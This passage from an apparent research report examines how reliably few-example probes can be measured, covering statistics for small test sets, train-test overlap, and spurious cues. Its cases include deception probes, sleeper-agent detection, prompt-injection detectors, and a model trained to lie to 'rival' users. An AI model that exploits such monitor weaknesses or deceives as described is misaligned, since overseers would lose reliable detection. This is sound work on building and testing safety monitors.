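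Their experiments with nine language models of the time, up to the largest GPT-3, measured how much the extra labels had helped. They gave each model five examples of a type of fact, such as where a person was born, and used cross-validation on those five to choose among about 12 wordings of the prompt. The chosen wordings were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones, which earlier work had found with held-out data. For most model sizes, the chosen wordings beat a random one only about 56% of the time. Using up to 40 examples brought no clear improvement.

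Training settings were just as hard to choose. Perez and colleagues compared 16 combinations of two settings across eight language tasks, using a method that fine-tunes a language model on 32 examples. The average score was 73.9 for a random combination, 73.0 for the one that cross-validation chose and 77.2 for the one that did best on the full validation data. A preliminary analysis suggested that choosing better-than-average settings would take several thousand examples. That estimate is for one method whose settings differed modestly in performance. Choosing a probe's layer should take fewer examples if performance differs greatly between layers.

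Some few-example probes also depend on labels that are not included in the example count. Checkervarty trains probes on ten examples but decides when to stop training using development sets of up to 1,908 labelled conversations. These come from the same sources as the test data, though no conversation appears in both. This matters most for the experiments with a general prompt, which represent a developer who knows nothing about the traffic to be monitored. A model wrote the training data for these experiments without information about that traffic, but the stopping rule used labelled samples of it.

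Those labels would have been more useful as training data. When Checkervarty trained probes on development conversations of the same kind as the test, they reached AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00, compared with 0.84 to 0.96 when trained on synthetic conversations of the right kind. The comparison between concepts is more reliable than the absolute scores, because those labels helped with every concept. A useful further test would be to train the ten-example probes for a fixed number of steps.

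Tyagi and Heimersheim keep the settings fixed in their main results, but in an appendix they choose the regularisation strength of their linear probes from eight values, using a separate pool of labelled data with equal numbers of positives and negatives. They state that the number of positives on their graphs includes only the examples that train the final probe, so a detector plotted at three positives needed more than three in total.

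Their main results also draw on earlier labelled experiments. They used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9b because baseline probes had worked best there in a previous study, and they chose the number of sparse-autoencoder features from results on more than 100 datasets. A developer facing a new kind of sabotage could do the same, so it is fair to borrow settings from other tasks as long as the report mentions it. It is not fair to borrow settings that someone tuned on the same task, and Perez and colleagues advise against doing so.

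Other choices can also depend on labelled examples that the reported number leaves out. Natarajan and colleagues chose a regularisation strength during their sweep over 2,000 probes, so the probe they then trained on one prompt pair relied on more than that pair. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* chose the layers for some earlier probes by their scores on a dataset of deceptive role-play, following the method of the researchers who designed those probes. It did this to give the older probes an advantage over its own. A full count would include every labelled example that influenced the layer, the regularisation, the stopping time or the threshold.

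### Could experts choose the settings?

Tyagi and Heimersheim reply that, with only a few known cases of misalignment, experts would study each one closely, watch how the probe behaves on it and choose settings by judgement. Their tuning pool is meant to simulate such experts. But this assumes that the experts' judgement would be as good as a set of extra labels, which is in doubt.

The best evidence for the reply to Perez and colleagues comes from text classification. *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (Schick and Schütze, 2021) tested a method that fine-tunes a language model under several written instructions and combines the results. With 10 or 100 training examples, the combination beat the best single instruction, so researchers didn't need to find out which instruction was best. Four instructions did nearly as well as 23, and performance hardly changed when more than half the instructions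 were random words. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered most, but the values earlier researchers normally used worked on all three test tasks.

They then applied these lessons to RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical tasks that gives competitors 50 training labels per task and no labelled development or test data. Their method averaged 69.6 on a scale of 100, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for people without special training. So experienced researchers can choose good settings without a development set, at least for tasks that resemble ones they know. Much of these researchers' judgement, though, came from earlier experiments with labels, including their own.

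The method failed on some tasks, which the average does not show. On hate speech it scored 48.3, while people scored 72.2. On another task, 49 of the 50 training examples had the same label, and the model gave every new text the same answer. The researchers noticed this but did not correct it, because the model already classified its training set perfectly. A safety team with one positive and 49 negatives would face much the same problem. Schick and Schütze say a major obstacle to using their method is that nobody knows in advance how well it will do on a given task.

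Experts built the linear probe at Google DeepMind using settings that worked well for their other probes, yet its median AUROC was 0.13 below that of ordinary logistic regression. They could see the problem because they had earlier results on the same kind of data to compare against. No such results would exist for a form of deception that nobody has caught before.

In a direct test, several experts would get the same few positives and each commit to settings before anyone scored the probes on other data. Researchers could then compare the experts' probes with one that uses default settings and one tuned on hundreds of labels. If the experts did no better than the defaults, the labelled pool would be a poor stand-in for their judgement. Until someone runs this test on safety detectors, results with default settings are the better guide to what a team with a handful of positives can expect.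 Teams could also average the scores of probes from several layers instead of picking the best probe, and the success of combined instructions suggests that this is worth trying.

### The same seed, different numbers

Even with every seed fixed, a finished detector can classify the same text differently from one run to the next. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition slightly affects the total, and graphics processors may add in a different order when they handle more texts at once. The number format also affects the result, because formats with fewer digits round more coarsely.

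In September 2026, Khatri measured the effect on three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*). He trained 768 probes to classify film reviews and text messages, then varied the number format and the batch size (how many texts the model processes together). Between two runs, 0.076% of verdicts differed for probes that read the last token of the prompt, and 2.76% differed for probes that read the twentieth generated token.

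Most of the increase came from changes in the text. When two possible next words are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues with a different sentence. In the coarser of two 16-bit formats, changing the batch size changed the twentieth token in 25% of the texts. Verdicts changed at 12.9% of positions where the two runs had produced different tokens, and at 0.15% of positions where the tokens matched. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

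Much of this doesn't show up in accuracy, because a newly correct verdict cancels a newly wrong one. At the twentieth token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by an average of only 0.31 percentage points. AUROC moved by at most 0.0005 on average and recall at a 1% false positive rate by at most 0.34 percentage points, so numerical noise can't explain a large difference between two detectors on a test set of this size (804 or 1,066 texts). But on a test of 40 generated replies, 2.76% of verdicts is about one reply, which can move recall on 20 positives by 5 percentage points.

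Safety detectors may be more sensitive than these figures suggest. The two tasks were easy, and Khatri expects more changes on harder data at low false positive rates, where more texts lie close to the threshold. He also trained each probe only once, so the study doesn't show whether rounding matters more or less than the seed. Retraining with the same seed on the same stored activations reproduced every result exactly, so a team that saves the generated replies and the activations can rule out numerical noise when it compares detectors. Any remaining differences will come from the data, the settings or the seed.

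## How much a small test set can show

A detector that catches all ten positives in a test could still miss almost a third of later positives. Even when the training examples, settings and seed are fixed, a test score is only an estimate, and its precision depends on how many positives and negatives the test contains. Detectors are trained on a handful of examples because positives are scarce, which also limits how well they can be tested.

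### Ten out of ten

Suppose a detector's true recall is *p* and the test positives are independent random draws from the positives it will encounter. The chance that it catches ten out of ten is *p*¹⁰, which is 2.5% if *p* is 69% and smaller if *p* is lower. An exact 95% (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes any *p* that gives less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as high as the observed one, or less than a 2.5% chance of a result at least as low. For ten out of ten, the interval therefore runs from 69% to 100%. For the toy detector at the start, which caught four out of five positives, it runs from 28% to 99%.

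The same reasoning applies to false alarms. If the true false positive rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent negatives is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *f* gives the highest rate that the test leaves open:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a detector raises no false alarms on n negatives, one can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 negatives, the bound is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 negatives without a false alarm. If there is one false alarm, the 3 becomes 4.7, so the test needs about 4,700 negatives.

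This bound puts the whole 5% on one side. A two-sided interval puts 2.5% on each side and changes the 3 to 3.7, which gives an upper limit of 1.2% for 300 negatives. Either convention is acceptable if the report names it.

At one-sided 95% confidence, a detector has to catch 29 out of 29 positives to show that its recall is above 90%, and 299 out of 299 to show that it is above 99%. A team with ten real positives cannot show either, however good its detector is.

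Many papers use a simpler interval based on the normal distribution. If *p̂* is the measured proportion, the interval is

*p̂* ± 1.96 √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* )

With a perfect score, the term under the root is zero and so is the width of the interval. With a score close to perfect, the interval can extend past 100%. Both happen in practice. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show examples from a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.)

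The Wilson interval fixes both problems with a small change. The normal interval calculates the standard error from the measured proportion, as if that were the true one. The Wilson interval instead tests each candidate value *p* using the standard error that *p* itself implies, and keeps the values that satisfy

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* )

Rearranging this gives a quadratic equation in *p*, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. For a perfect score, the lower end is *n*/(*n* + 3.84).

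| Positives caught | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100–100% | 72–100% | 69–100% |
| 18 of 20 | 77–103% | 70–97% | 68–99% |
| 45 of 50 | 82–98% | 79–96% | 78–97% |
| 90 of 100 | 84–96% | 83–94% | 82–95% |

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 20,000 test sets at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and it did worse on smaller tests. The Wilson interval came close to 95% at every size, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. They recommend these two over the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. But the exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, and someone about to rely on a detector may reasonably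 prefer an interval that is too wide.

### The standard error of an AUROC

AUROC compares every positive with every negative, so a test with 20 of each yields 400 comparisons. Each text appears in 20 of them, so the comparisons are not independent. A single negative with an unusually high score can make many of them come out wrong.

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, worked out how to account for this in order to compare methods of medical imaging. For a true AUROC of *A*, with *n*₊ positives and *n*₋ negatives, the standard error is

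SE = √( [ *A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₊ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₋ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²) ] / (*n*₊*n*₋) )

Here *Q*₁ is the probability that two random positives both outscore the same random negative, and *Q*₂ is the probability that one random positive outscores two random negatives. If comparisons that share a text were independent, both would equal *A*² and the last two terms would vanish. The exact values of *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the standard error changes little from one plausible distribution to another. They suggest a simple approximation:

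*Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*)

For an AUROC of 0.95 with 20 positives and 20 negatives, *A*² is 0.9025, *Q*₁ is 0.9048 and *Q*₂ is 0.9256. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.0475, 0.0430 and 0.4397, which add up to 0.530. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.036.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give an interval from 0.88 to 1.02, but an AUROC can't be above 1. One remedy is to calculate the interval for the log-odds, log(*A*/(1 − *A*)), whose standard error is SE/(*A*(1 − *A*)), and convert the ends back to AUROCs, which gives 0.81 to 0.99.

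| Positives and negatives, each | Standard error at an AUROC of 0.95 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.68–0.99 |
| 20 | 0.036 | 0.81–0.99 |
| 50 | 0.023 | 0.88–0.98 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.91–0.97 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.93–0.96 |

Halving the standard error takes about four times as many cases. *Revisiting sample size planning for receiver operating characteristic studies* (2022) calculates that, when the true AUROC is 0.9, a study needs 412 cases, half of them positive, for an 80% chance that the lower limit of its confidence interval is above 0.85. Comparing two detectors takes more cases. Hanley and McNeil require 228 positives and 228 negatives for each detector to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.95. Fewer texts are enough if both detectors score the same ones, because a difficult text tends to lower both scores.

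Adding negatives lowers the standard error only to a limit set by the number of positives. In the worked example, with 20 positives, increasing the negatives from 20 to 2,000 lowers the standard error from 0.036 to 0.034. The approximation behind these figures overstates it here. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, the standard error falls from 0.032 to 0.022.

The formula helps explain a puzzling result from a 2026 rerun of Apollo Research's deception probes on smaller models. On a collection of role-play dialogues, one way of splitting the data into training and validation sets gave AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the seed. The seed presumably changed which dialogues were in the validation set. Unstable training is an unlikely explanation, because the probes were logistic regressions, which hardly depend on the seed if the data stay the same.

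That set included only about 17 of the collection's 84 honest dialogues and, assuming the same proportion, about 41 of its 203 deceptive ones. At an AUROC of 0.94, the standard error for a test of this size is 0.03. The range from 0.88 to 0.97 is three standard errors wide, about what you would expect from testing a single unchanged probe on ten fresh samples. Test noise alone could explain most of the spread, though the probes may also have differed a little because each split changed the training dialogues too.

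Such an interval accounts only for random variation in which test cases were drawn from the source. It does not account for a change of source, and the rerun's probes averaged close to chance on other deception datasets.

### When the error bar disappears

Another common way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets from the original one, with replacement, and recalculates the metric each time. The middle 95% of these values is the interval. The method needs no formula and works for almost any metric, but it fails when a detector looks perfect. If every positive outscores every negative in the original test set, the same is true in every resample, so the AUROC is always 1 and the interval has no width.

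The DeLong method, a standard alternative that estimates the variance from the scores themselves, also gives a zero-width interval. The R package pROC offers both methods and displays a warning when this happens. Its help file, Debian's *ci.Rd*, calls such an interval misleading.

A safe lower limit on the true AUROC is easy to work out by hand. Matching each of the 20 positives with a different negative gives 20 pairs that share no texts. If the true AUROC is *A*, the detector ranks all 20 pairs correctly with probability *A*²⁰. Perfect separation requires all 20 to be ranked correctly, so its probability is at most *A*²⁰. Setting *A*²⁰ equal to 2.5% gives a lower limit of 0.83, without any assumption about how the scores are distributed. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, the limit is 0.69, the same as for recall after ten detections out of ten. With 100 of each, it is 0.96.

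This limit is cautious because it uses only 20 of the 400 comparisons. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an experiment with separate pairs needs 200 images to be as precise as an ordinary one with 109. A less cautious method is to put the AUROC into the Wilson formula as if it were a proportion of all 40 texts, which gives a lower limit of 0.91. Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, found that this interval covered the true value almost 95% of the time when the true AUROC was 0.9, but coverage fell to 92% for lower AUROCs.

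Kottas and colleagues compared ten kinds of confidence interval for AUROC in 10,000 simulated studies per setting. With 40 cases in total and a true AUROC of 0.9, three standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 88 to 90% of the time. An interval based on log-odds contained it about 95 to 96% of the time across the sample sizes and AUROCs in the main comparison. However, that interval could not be computed in 14 of the 10,000 small studies, because the measured AUROC was exactly 1.

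When one class was nine times as large as the other, the median coverage of the simple intervals proposed by Kottas and colleagues fell to 76–78%, because their formulas use only the total number of cases. The log-odds interval's coverage was only slightly below 95%. A safety test with a few positives and hundreds of negatives therefore needs a formula that uses both counts.

Even without perfect separation, bootstrap intervals can be poor when there are very few positives. The number of different resamples of *n* positives is (2*n* − 1 choose *n*), which is 462 for six positives but only ten for three, so 10,000 bootstrap runs on three positives mostly repeat the same ten combinations. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a paper on credit ratings in which the positives are borrowers who default, predicts that bootstrap intervals for AUROC will become less reliable with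 six or fewer positives, or with tied scores.

On small test sets, the simple Hanley–McNeil formula may be a safer way to estimate the standard error of the AUC than the DeLong method. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* compared the two on 40 drug-target datasets and found close agreement. They disagreed most on the two datasets with the fewest positives, 8 and 16, where the DeLong estimate is likely to be noisy.

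### One negative can set the threshold

Measuring recall at a low false positive rate takes a larger test set than measuring AUROC. Suppose the test set has 100 negatives and the report gives recall at a false positive rate of 1%. This allows one false alarm, so the threshold goes just above the second-highest score among the negatives. The reported recall is the share of positives above that score. If that negative had scored higher or had not been in the sample, the reported recall could have been different, even with the same detector and the same positives.

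The reported false positive rate is uncertain too. A new negative has a 2/101 chance of outscoring the second-highest of 100, so a threshold set at that score has an actual false positive rate of about 2% on average, twice the reported 1%. In any one test, the actual rate could easily be between 0.2% and 5.4%.

A small error in the measured false positive rate matters more when the ROC curve is steep at low rates, and it can be very steep. In Anthropic's main sleeper-agent result, recall was 97% at a false positive rate of 5%, 89% at 1% and 26% at 0.1%. If someone tested a detector with this curve on 100 harmless prompts, a single prompt could change the recall reported "at 1%" from about 97% to well below 89%.

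The remedy is to use more negatives. If *k* negatives score above the threshold, the relative error in the false positive rate is roughly 1/√*k*, which is about 32% for ten false alarms and 10% for a hundred. A test needs 1,000 negatives to base a rate of 1% on ten false alarms, and 10,000 for a rate of 0.1%. Harmless text is usually easy to collect, so adding negatives is often feasible. The uncertainty in the recall still depends on the number of positives, so the intervals for 10 or 20 positives in the first table apply however many negatives the test has.

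### Two hundred items that count as nineteen

These calculations assume the test cases are independent. Test sets written by a language model often break this assumption, because many of the texts come from the same few instructions or scenarios. If a detector fails on one text from a scenario, it will probably fail on others.

The design effect applies to test items as it did earlier to tokens from one reply. Correlated items carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose a test has 200 positives, 20 from each of 10 templates, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5, so the test carries as much information as 200/10.5, or about 19, independent positives. If recall is 90%, the 95% normal interval is about ±4 percentage points with 200 independent positives and ±13 with 19.

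More items from the same templates would hardly help. The effective sample size is already 19, and adding items to each template can only bring it close to 20, which is the number of templates (10) divided by the correlation (0.5). Ten new templates with 20 items each would double the effective size.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the number of templates behind a test set affects the reliability of a language model's score, using school mathematics problems generated in many versions from each template. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws of problems. When they came from 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, because its formula uses the number of problems and not the number of templates, so the share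 of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

With 10 templates, resampling whole templates in the bootstrap instead of single problems raised coverage to 85%. Coverage didn't go higher because 10 templates are too few to give a good estimate of how much templates differ. Bowyer and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated clustered questions. On small tests, even the standard correction for clusters gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals with the right coverage.

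Qiu worked around this by estimating the correlation from other data. The correlation was 0.74 on templates that were not in the test, so Qiu multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. This raised coverage with 10 templates to 93%. A researcher testing a deception probe could do the same with an earlier probe's results on similar scenarios, though the correlation might differ for the new probe.

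A shared source sometimes matters less than this. On a benchmark of software tasks from 12 code repositories, Qiu found that the repository explained only about 3% of the variation in whether a typical AI system solved a task. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points. A researcher has to measure whether a set of deception scenarios behaves more like the mathematics templates or the repositories.

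The Hanley–McNeil formula also assumes independent cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* notes that the formula may understate the uncertainty when one patient contributes several lesions. A safety detector's test set has the same problem when it includes several replies from one conversation or several conversations from one scenario. The simplest precaution is to report the number of independent sources next to the number of texts.

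### What cross-validation estimates

When there is little labelled data, setting some aside for testing seems wasteful. Five-fold cross-validation uses each fifth of the data in turn as the test set, so every example is used for testing.

Five-fold cross-validation produces five detectors, but the researcher will normally use a sixth, trained on all the data. The cross-validated score estimates how well the training recipe does on average with four-fifths as many examples. With ten positives, each of the five detectors trains on eight, so the score is probably slightly too low for a detector trained on all ten. The researcher also can't tell from the score whether the final detector happened to get a good or bad sample of training examples.

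Researchers often report the standard deviation of the five scores, or divide it by √5 and call the result a standard error. That division is correct only for independent scores, and these five aren't independent. Any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their examples. Each example is also used to test one detector and train the other four, so an unusual example can affect all five scores.

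If any two of the five scores have a correlation of *c* and each has a variance of σ², the variance of their average is

σ²(1 + 4*c*)/5

The usual calculation is meant to estimate σ²/5, which is too low when scores are correlated, and its result tends to be lower still. Correlated scores lie closer together than independent ones, so their sample variance averages only σ²(1 − *c*). With *c* = 0.2, the true variance of the average is 0.36σ² and the usual estimate is 0.16σ², so the true standard error is 1.5 times the reported one.

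A researcher can't correct for this by measuring *c*, because one run of cross-validation gives only one set of five scores. *Cross-validation* (2021) and *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) both cite a proof that there is no unbiased estimator of the variance of a cross-validated score. The 2021 paper also credits the statistician Frank Harrell with pointing out that cross-validation intervals have the wrong coverage for high-dimensional logistic regression, which researchers use to train many probes.

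Repeating the whole procedure with new random splits averages out the luck of how the examples were divided, and with a hundred repeats the average hardly moves. But every repeat uses the same examples, so the small spread that remains does not show how much the score would change with new ones. *Machine Learning for Clinical Outcome Prediction After Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, a review of models that predict how patients fare after heart-valve surgery, did not treat either kind of spread as a confidence interval. Where a study gave no valid interval but reported the number of patients with and without the outcome, the review used the Hanley–McNeil formula instead.

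The spread across folds can be a fair guide to the uncertainty of a score from one fold. Steinbach, Gernhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning State-of-the-Art with Uncertainties*, trained three image classifiers on 20 folds with 670 test images each. With a single seed, the standard deviation across folds agreed well with the formula for the error of a proportion. When they combined results from six seeds, the formula consistently underestimated the error because it does not include differences between training runs. Few-example detectors have much smaller folds and more variable training, so this agreement may not hold for them.

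The deception-probe rerun switched to five-fold cross-validation after results varied widely between seeds. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC on role-play was 0.9365, just below the minimum of 0.94 set beforehand. Treating all 287 dialogues as one test set gives a Hanley–McNeil standard error of about 0.014, four times the shortfall of 0.0035. This probably understates the uncertainty, since it leaves out the variation between the five probes. The result therefore doesn't show whether the true AUROC is above or below the minimum.

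### One correct flag in a hundred

However well a test measures recall and the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct, called precision, also depends on the base rate. If positives make up a share π of the traffic,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and one conversation in 10,000 is positive. In a million conversations, the detector flags 90 of the 100 positives. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, or 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are correct, which is fewer than one in a hundred.

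On a balanced test with 100 positives and 100 negatives, the same detector would typically raise 90 correct flags and one false alarm, so about 99% of its flags would be correct. That share is much lower in the traffic because it has 9,999 negatives for each positive, while the test has one. Traffic with 100 positives would therefore produce about ten thousand false alarms.

| Base rate | Correct flags at a 1% false positive rate | Correct flags at a 0.01% false positive rate |
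|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 47% |

The table assumes 90% recall throughout. A detector's usefulness in practice also depends on how serious false alarms are compared with misses, as Hanley and McNeil note for medical images.

A detector with a precision of 0.9% can still be useful. In the example, it flags about 10,000 of a million conversations, including 90% of the positives, so a slower, more accurate check would only have to process about 1% of the traffic. The detector would be a poor basis for automatically suspending accounts, because about 111 of every 112 suspensions would be mistakes.

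The base rate also determines how large a test needs to be. If one conversation in 10,000 is positive, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.009% for half of the flags to be correct. By the rule of three, confirming a rate this low takes about 33,000 negatives with no false alarms. The validation set for the Gemini cyberattack probes, which is large for this field, had 8,283 harmless prompts.

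A detector that raises no false alarms on 300 negatives could have an actual false positive rate anywhere from zero to nearly 1%. At this base rate, that is the difference between all of its flags being correct and fewer than one in a hundred being correct.

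## Overlap and shared cues between training and test data

If the test texts share some feature with the training texts besides the unsafe property, a detector can score well by recognising that feature instead. Adding more test texts of the same kind narrows the confidence interval around the score, but doesn't make the score a better measure of how well the detector recognises the unsafe property.

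### From copies to accidental cues

Suppose a coding assistant falsely replies "I ran the tests and they all passed", and a researcher uses this reply as a positive training example for a deception probe. Texts in the test set can overlap with it in at least five ways.

| Overlap | Example of an overlapping test text |
|---|---|
| Duplicate | "I ran the tests and they all passed" |
| Near-duplicate | "I ran all the tests and they passed" |
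| Same question | Another false answer to the same user's "Did you run the tests?" |
| Same template or generating model | "I ran the backups and they all finished", which the same language model wrote from the same instruction |
| Same accidental cue | A lie about something else, after a prompt that begins "You are being graded", as every deceptive training example does |

Exact copies of training texts are the easiest overlap to find, and sometimes they barely affect the test score. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a safety classifier trained on 464,092 texts. An audit found that 199 of the 1,964 prompts in one public test set exactly matched training texts. Removing them changed the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.8229 to 0.8230. Copies matter more on the small tests typical of few-example detectors. A linear probe almost always classifies its own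 training texts correctly, so two copies among 20 test positives account for about 10 percentage points of recall, however poorly the probe does on the rest.

A search for overlap can miss near-duplicates. The same audit found a 27.1% overlap between the training data and a Russian set of prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text for a model to read. It found only a 0.07% overlap for an English set translated from the same original items.

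If all answers to a question have the same label, a probe that saw some of them in training can label the others by recognising the question. For their dataset of true and false answers, Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers per question from GPT-4o and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time, so all answers to a question had the same label. The dataset had about 10,000 answers to roughly 6,000 questions, which means at least half of the answers shared a question with another answer. A random split would have put many of the same questions in both the training and test data. Tillman and Mossing prevented this by keeping all answers to a question on the same side of the split.

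A shared template can affect a detector's test results more than shared content does. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) evaluated 15 released prompt injection detectors. The training data for one of them, PIGuard, included 1,116 full inputs from the BIPIA benchmark. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use tools such as email and calendars. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu put all 62 inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections that used the 53 attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those that used the other nine, so training on an attack did not help once the attack appeared in a different form.

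An accidental cue is a feature that correlates with the label only because of how the dataset was built. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe to distinguish evaluation prompts from ordinary use, with benchmark questions as the evaluation examples and user chats as the ordinary ones. The benchmark questions were about twice as long as the chats, so Devbunova matched the two groups by length. The probe classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the chats as evaluation. But it also classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as evaluation after a language model rewrote them in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice.

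### Why fewer examples leave more cues

When a probe is trained on a single contrast pair, like the one Anthropic used, every difference between the two texts fits the labels perfectly, so it is impossible to tell from the pair alone which difference the probe learned.

More examples rule out coincidences quickly. Suppose a cue has nothing to do with the label and appears at random in half of all texts. With *n* positives and *n* negatives, the chance that it separates them perfectly, in either direction, is

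2 × (1/2)^(2*n*)

Out of 1,000 such cues, about 500 fit the labels when there is one example per class, about two fit when there are five, and almost certainly none fit when there are ten. A well-matched pair helps because most potential cues are the same in both texts.

But if the way the researcher made the positives gives every one of them a cue that the negatives lack, the cue still separates the two classes after a million examples. In the Gaussian model from earlier sections, suppose the unsafe property shifts the activations by 2 in one direction, and a cue shifts them by 3 in a perpendicular direction. If every positive training example has the cue and no negative one does, a difference-of-means probe points along the sum of the two shifts, even with unlimited data.

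| Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Positives have the cue, negatives don't | 0.99 |
| No text has the cue | 0.78 |
| Negatives have the cue, positives don't | 0.16 |

A probe aligned only with the property would score 0.92 in all three tests, but a researcher who ran only the top-row test would choose the worse probe.

### Probes that follow wording

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes for malicious requests detect harm or wording. Each probe was trained on one collection of malicious requests and one of harmless requests, with at most 500 texts from each. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out texts from the same two collections. A naive Bayes classifier that counted only words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%.

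GPT-4o then rewrote the malicious requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. For instance, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o also paraphrased these harmless versions so that they no longer had the phrasing of the malicious requests. The table gives accuracy for AdvBench, one of the malicious collections.

| Model probed | Original test | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
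|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes wrongly flagged at least 73% of the harmless rewrites in the table. Across four malicious collections, accuracy on the rewrites was 63 to 91 percentage points lower than on the original tests. Individual words also caused errors. The probes flagged 40 to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

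This is strong evidence that these probes relied on phrasing and vocabulary, but it doesn't show that every probe must. The harmless training texts came from general collections of instructions and questions, so they did little to teach the probe that a harmless request can be phrased like a malicious one. When Wang and colleagues asked the three models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each collection. The rewriting prompt may also have exaggerated the effect, because it asked for harmless words that resemble the harmful ones and gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money".

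One remedy is to add training examples that break the link between the cue and the label. Devbunova did this for evaluation awareness by adding ordinary requests in benchmark format and evaluation texts in conversational style. The share of reformatted ordinary requests that the probe misclassified as evaluation fell from 94.5% to 7.2%. But the test texts came from the same four sources as the training texts, so the new probe may partly have learned to recognise each source.

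### When truth and obedience coincide

Sometimes the training data cannot separate the property a detector is meant to find from a cue that occurs with it. For example, a researcher may train a truth probe on situations in which the model is supposed to answer honestly, where the true answer is also the one the instructions call for.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this problem with a game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

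| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the last two columns are identical, so labeling trials by the secret bit produces the same probe as labeling them by the prescribed answer. More ally trials reduce sampling error, but they can't show which column the probe follows. For rivals, the columns are opposites, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer add up to 1.

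Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, and it then lied on every rival trial. Probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth on rival trials. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there. A researcher who saw only the first score could easily conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The probes trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. Because the prompt states the secret bit, these probes may have detected a stored copy of the input instead of anything like a belief.

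Testing a probe on held-out ally trials doesn't show whether it will fail on rival trials. In one experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Deception probes trained on a pair of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, have a similar weakness. The training label records which instruction the model received, while the researcher wants to know whether the model lied. If both instructions are equally common, Jayabahu calculates that the two labels agree at a rate of

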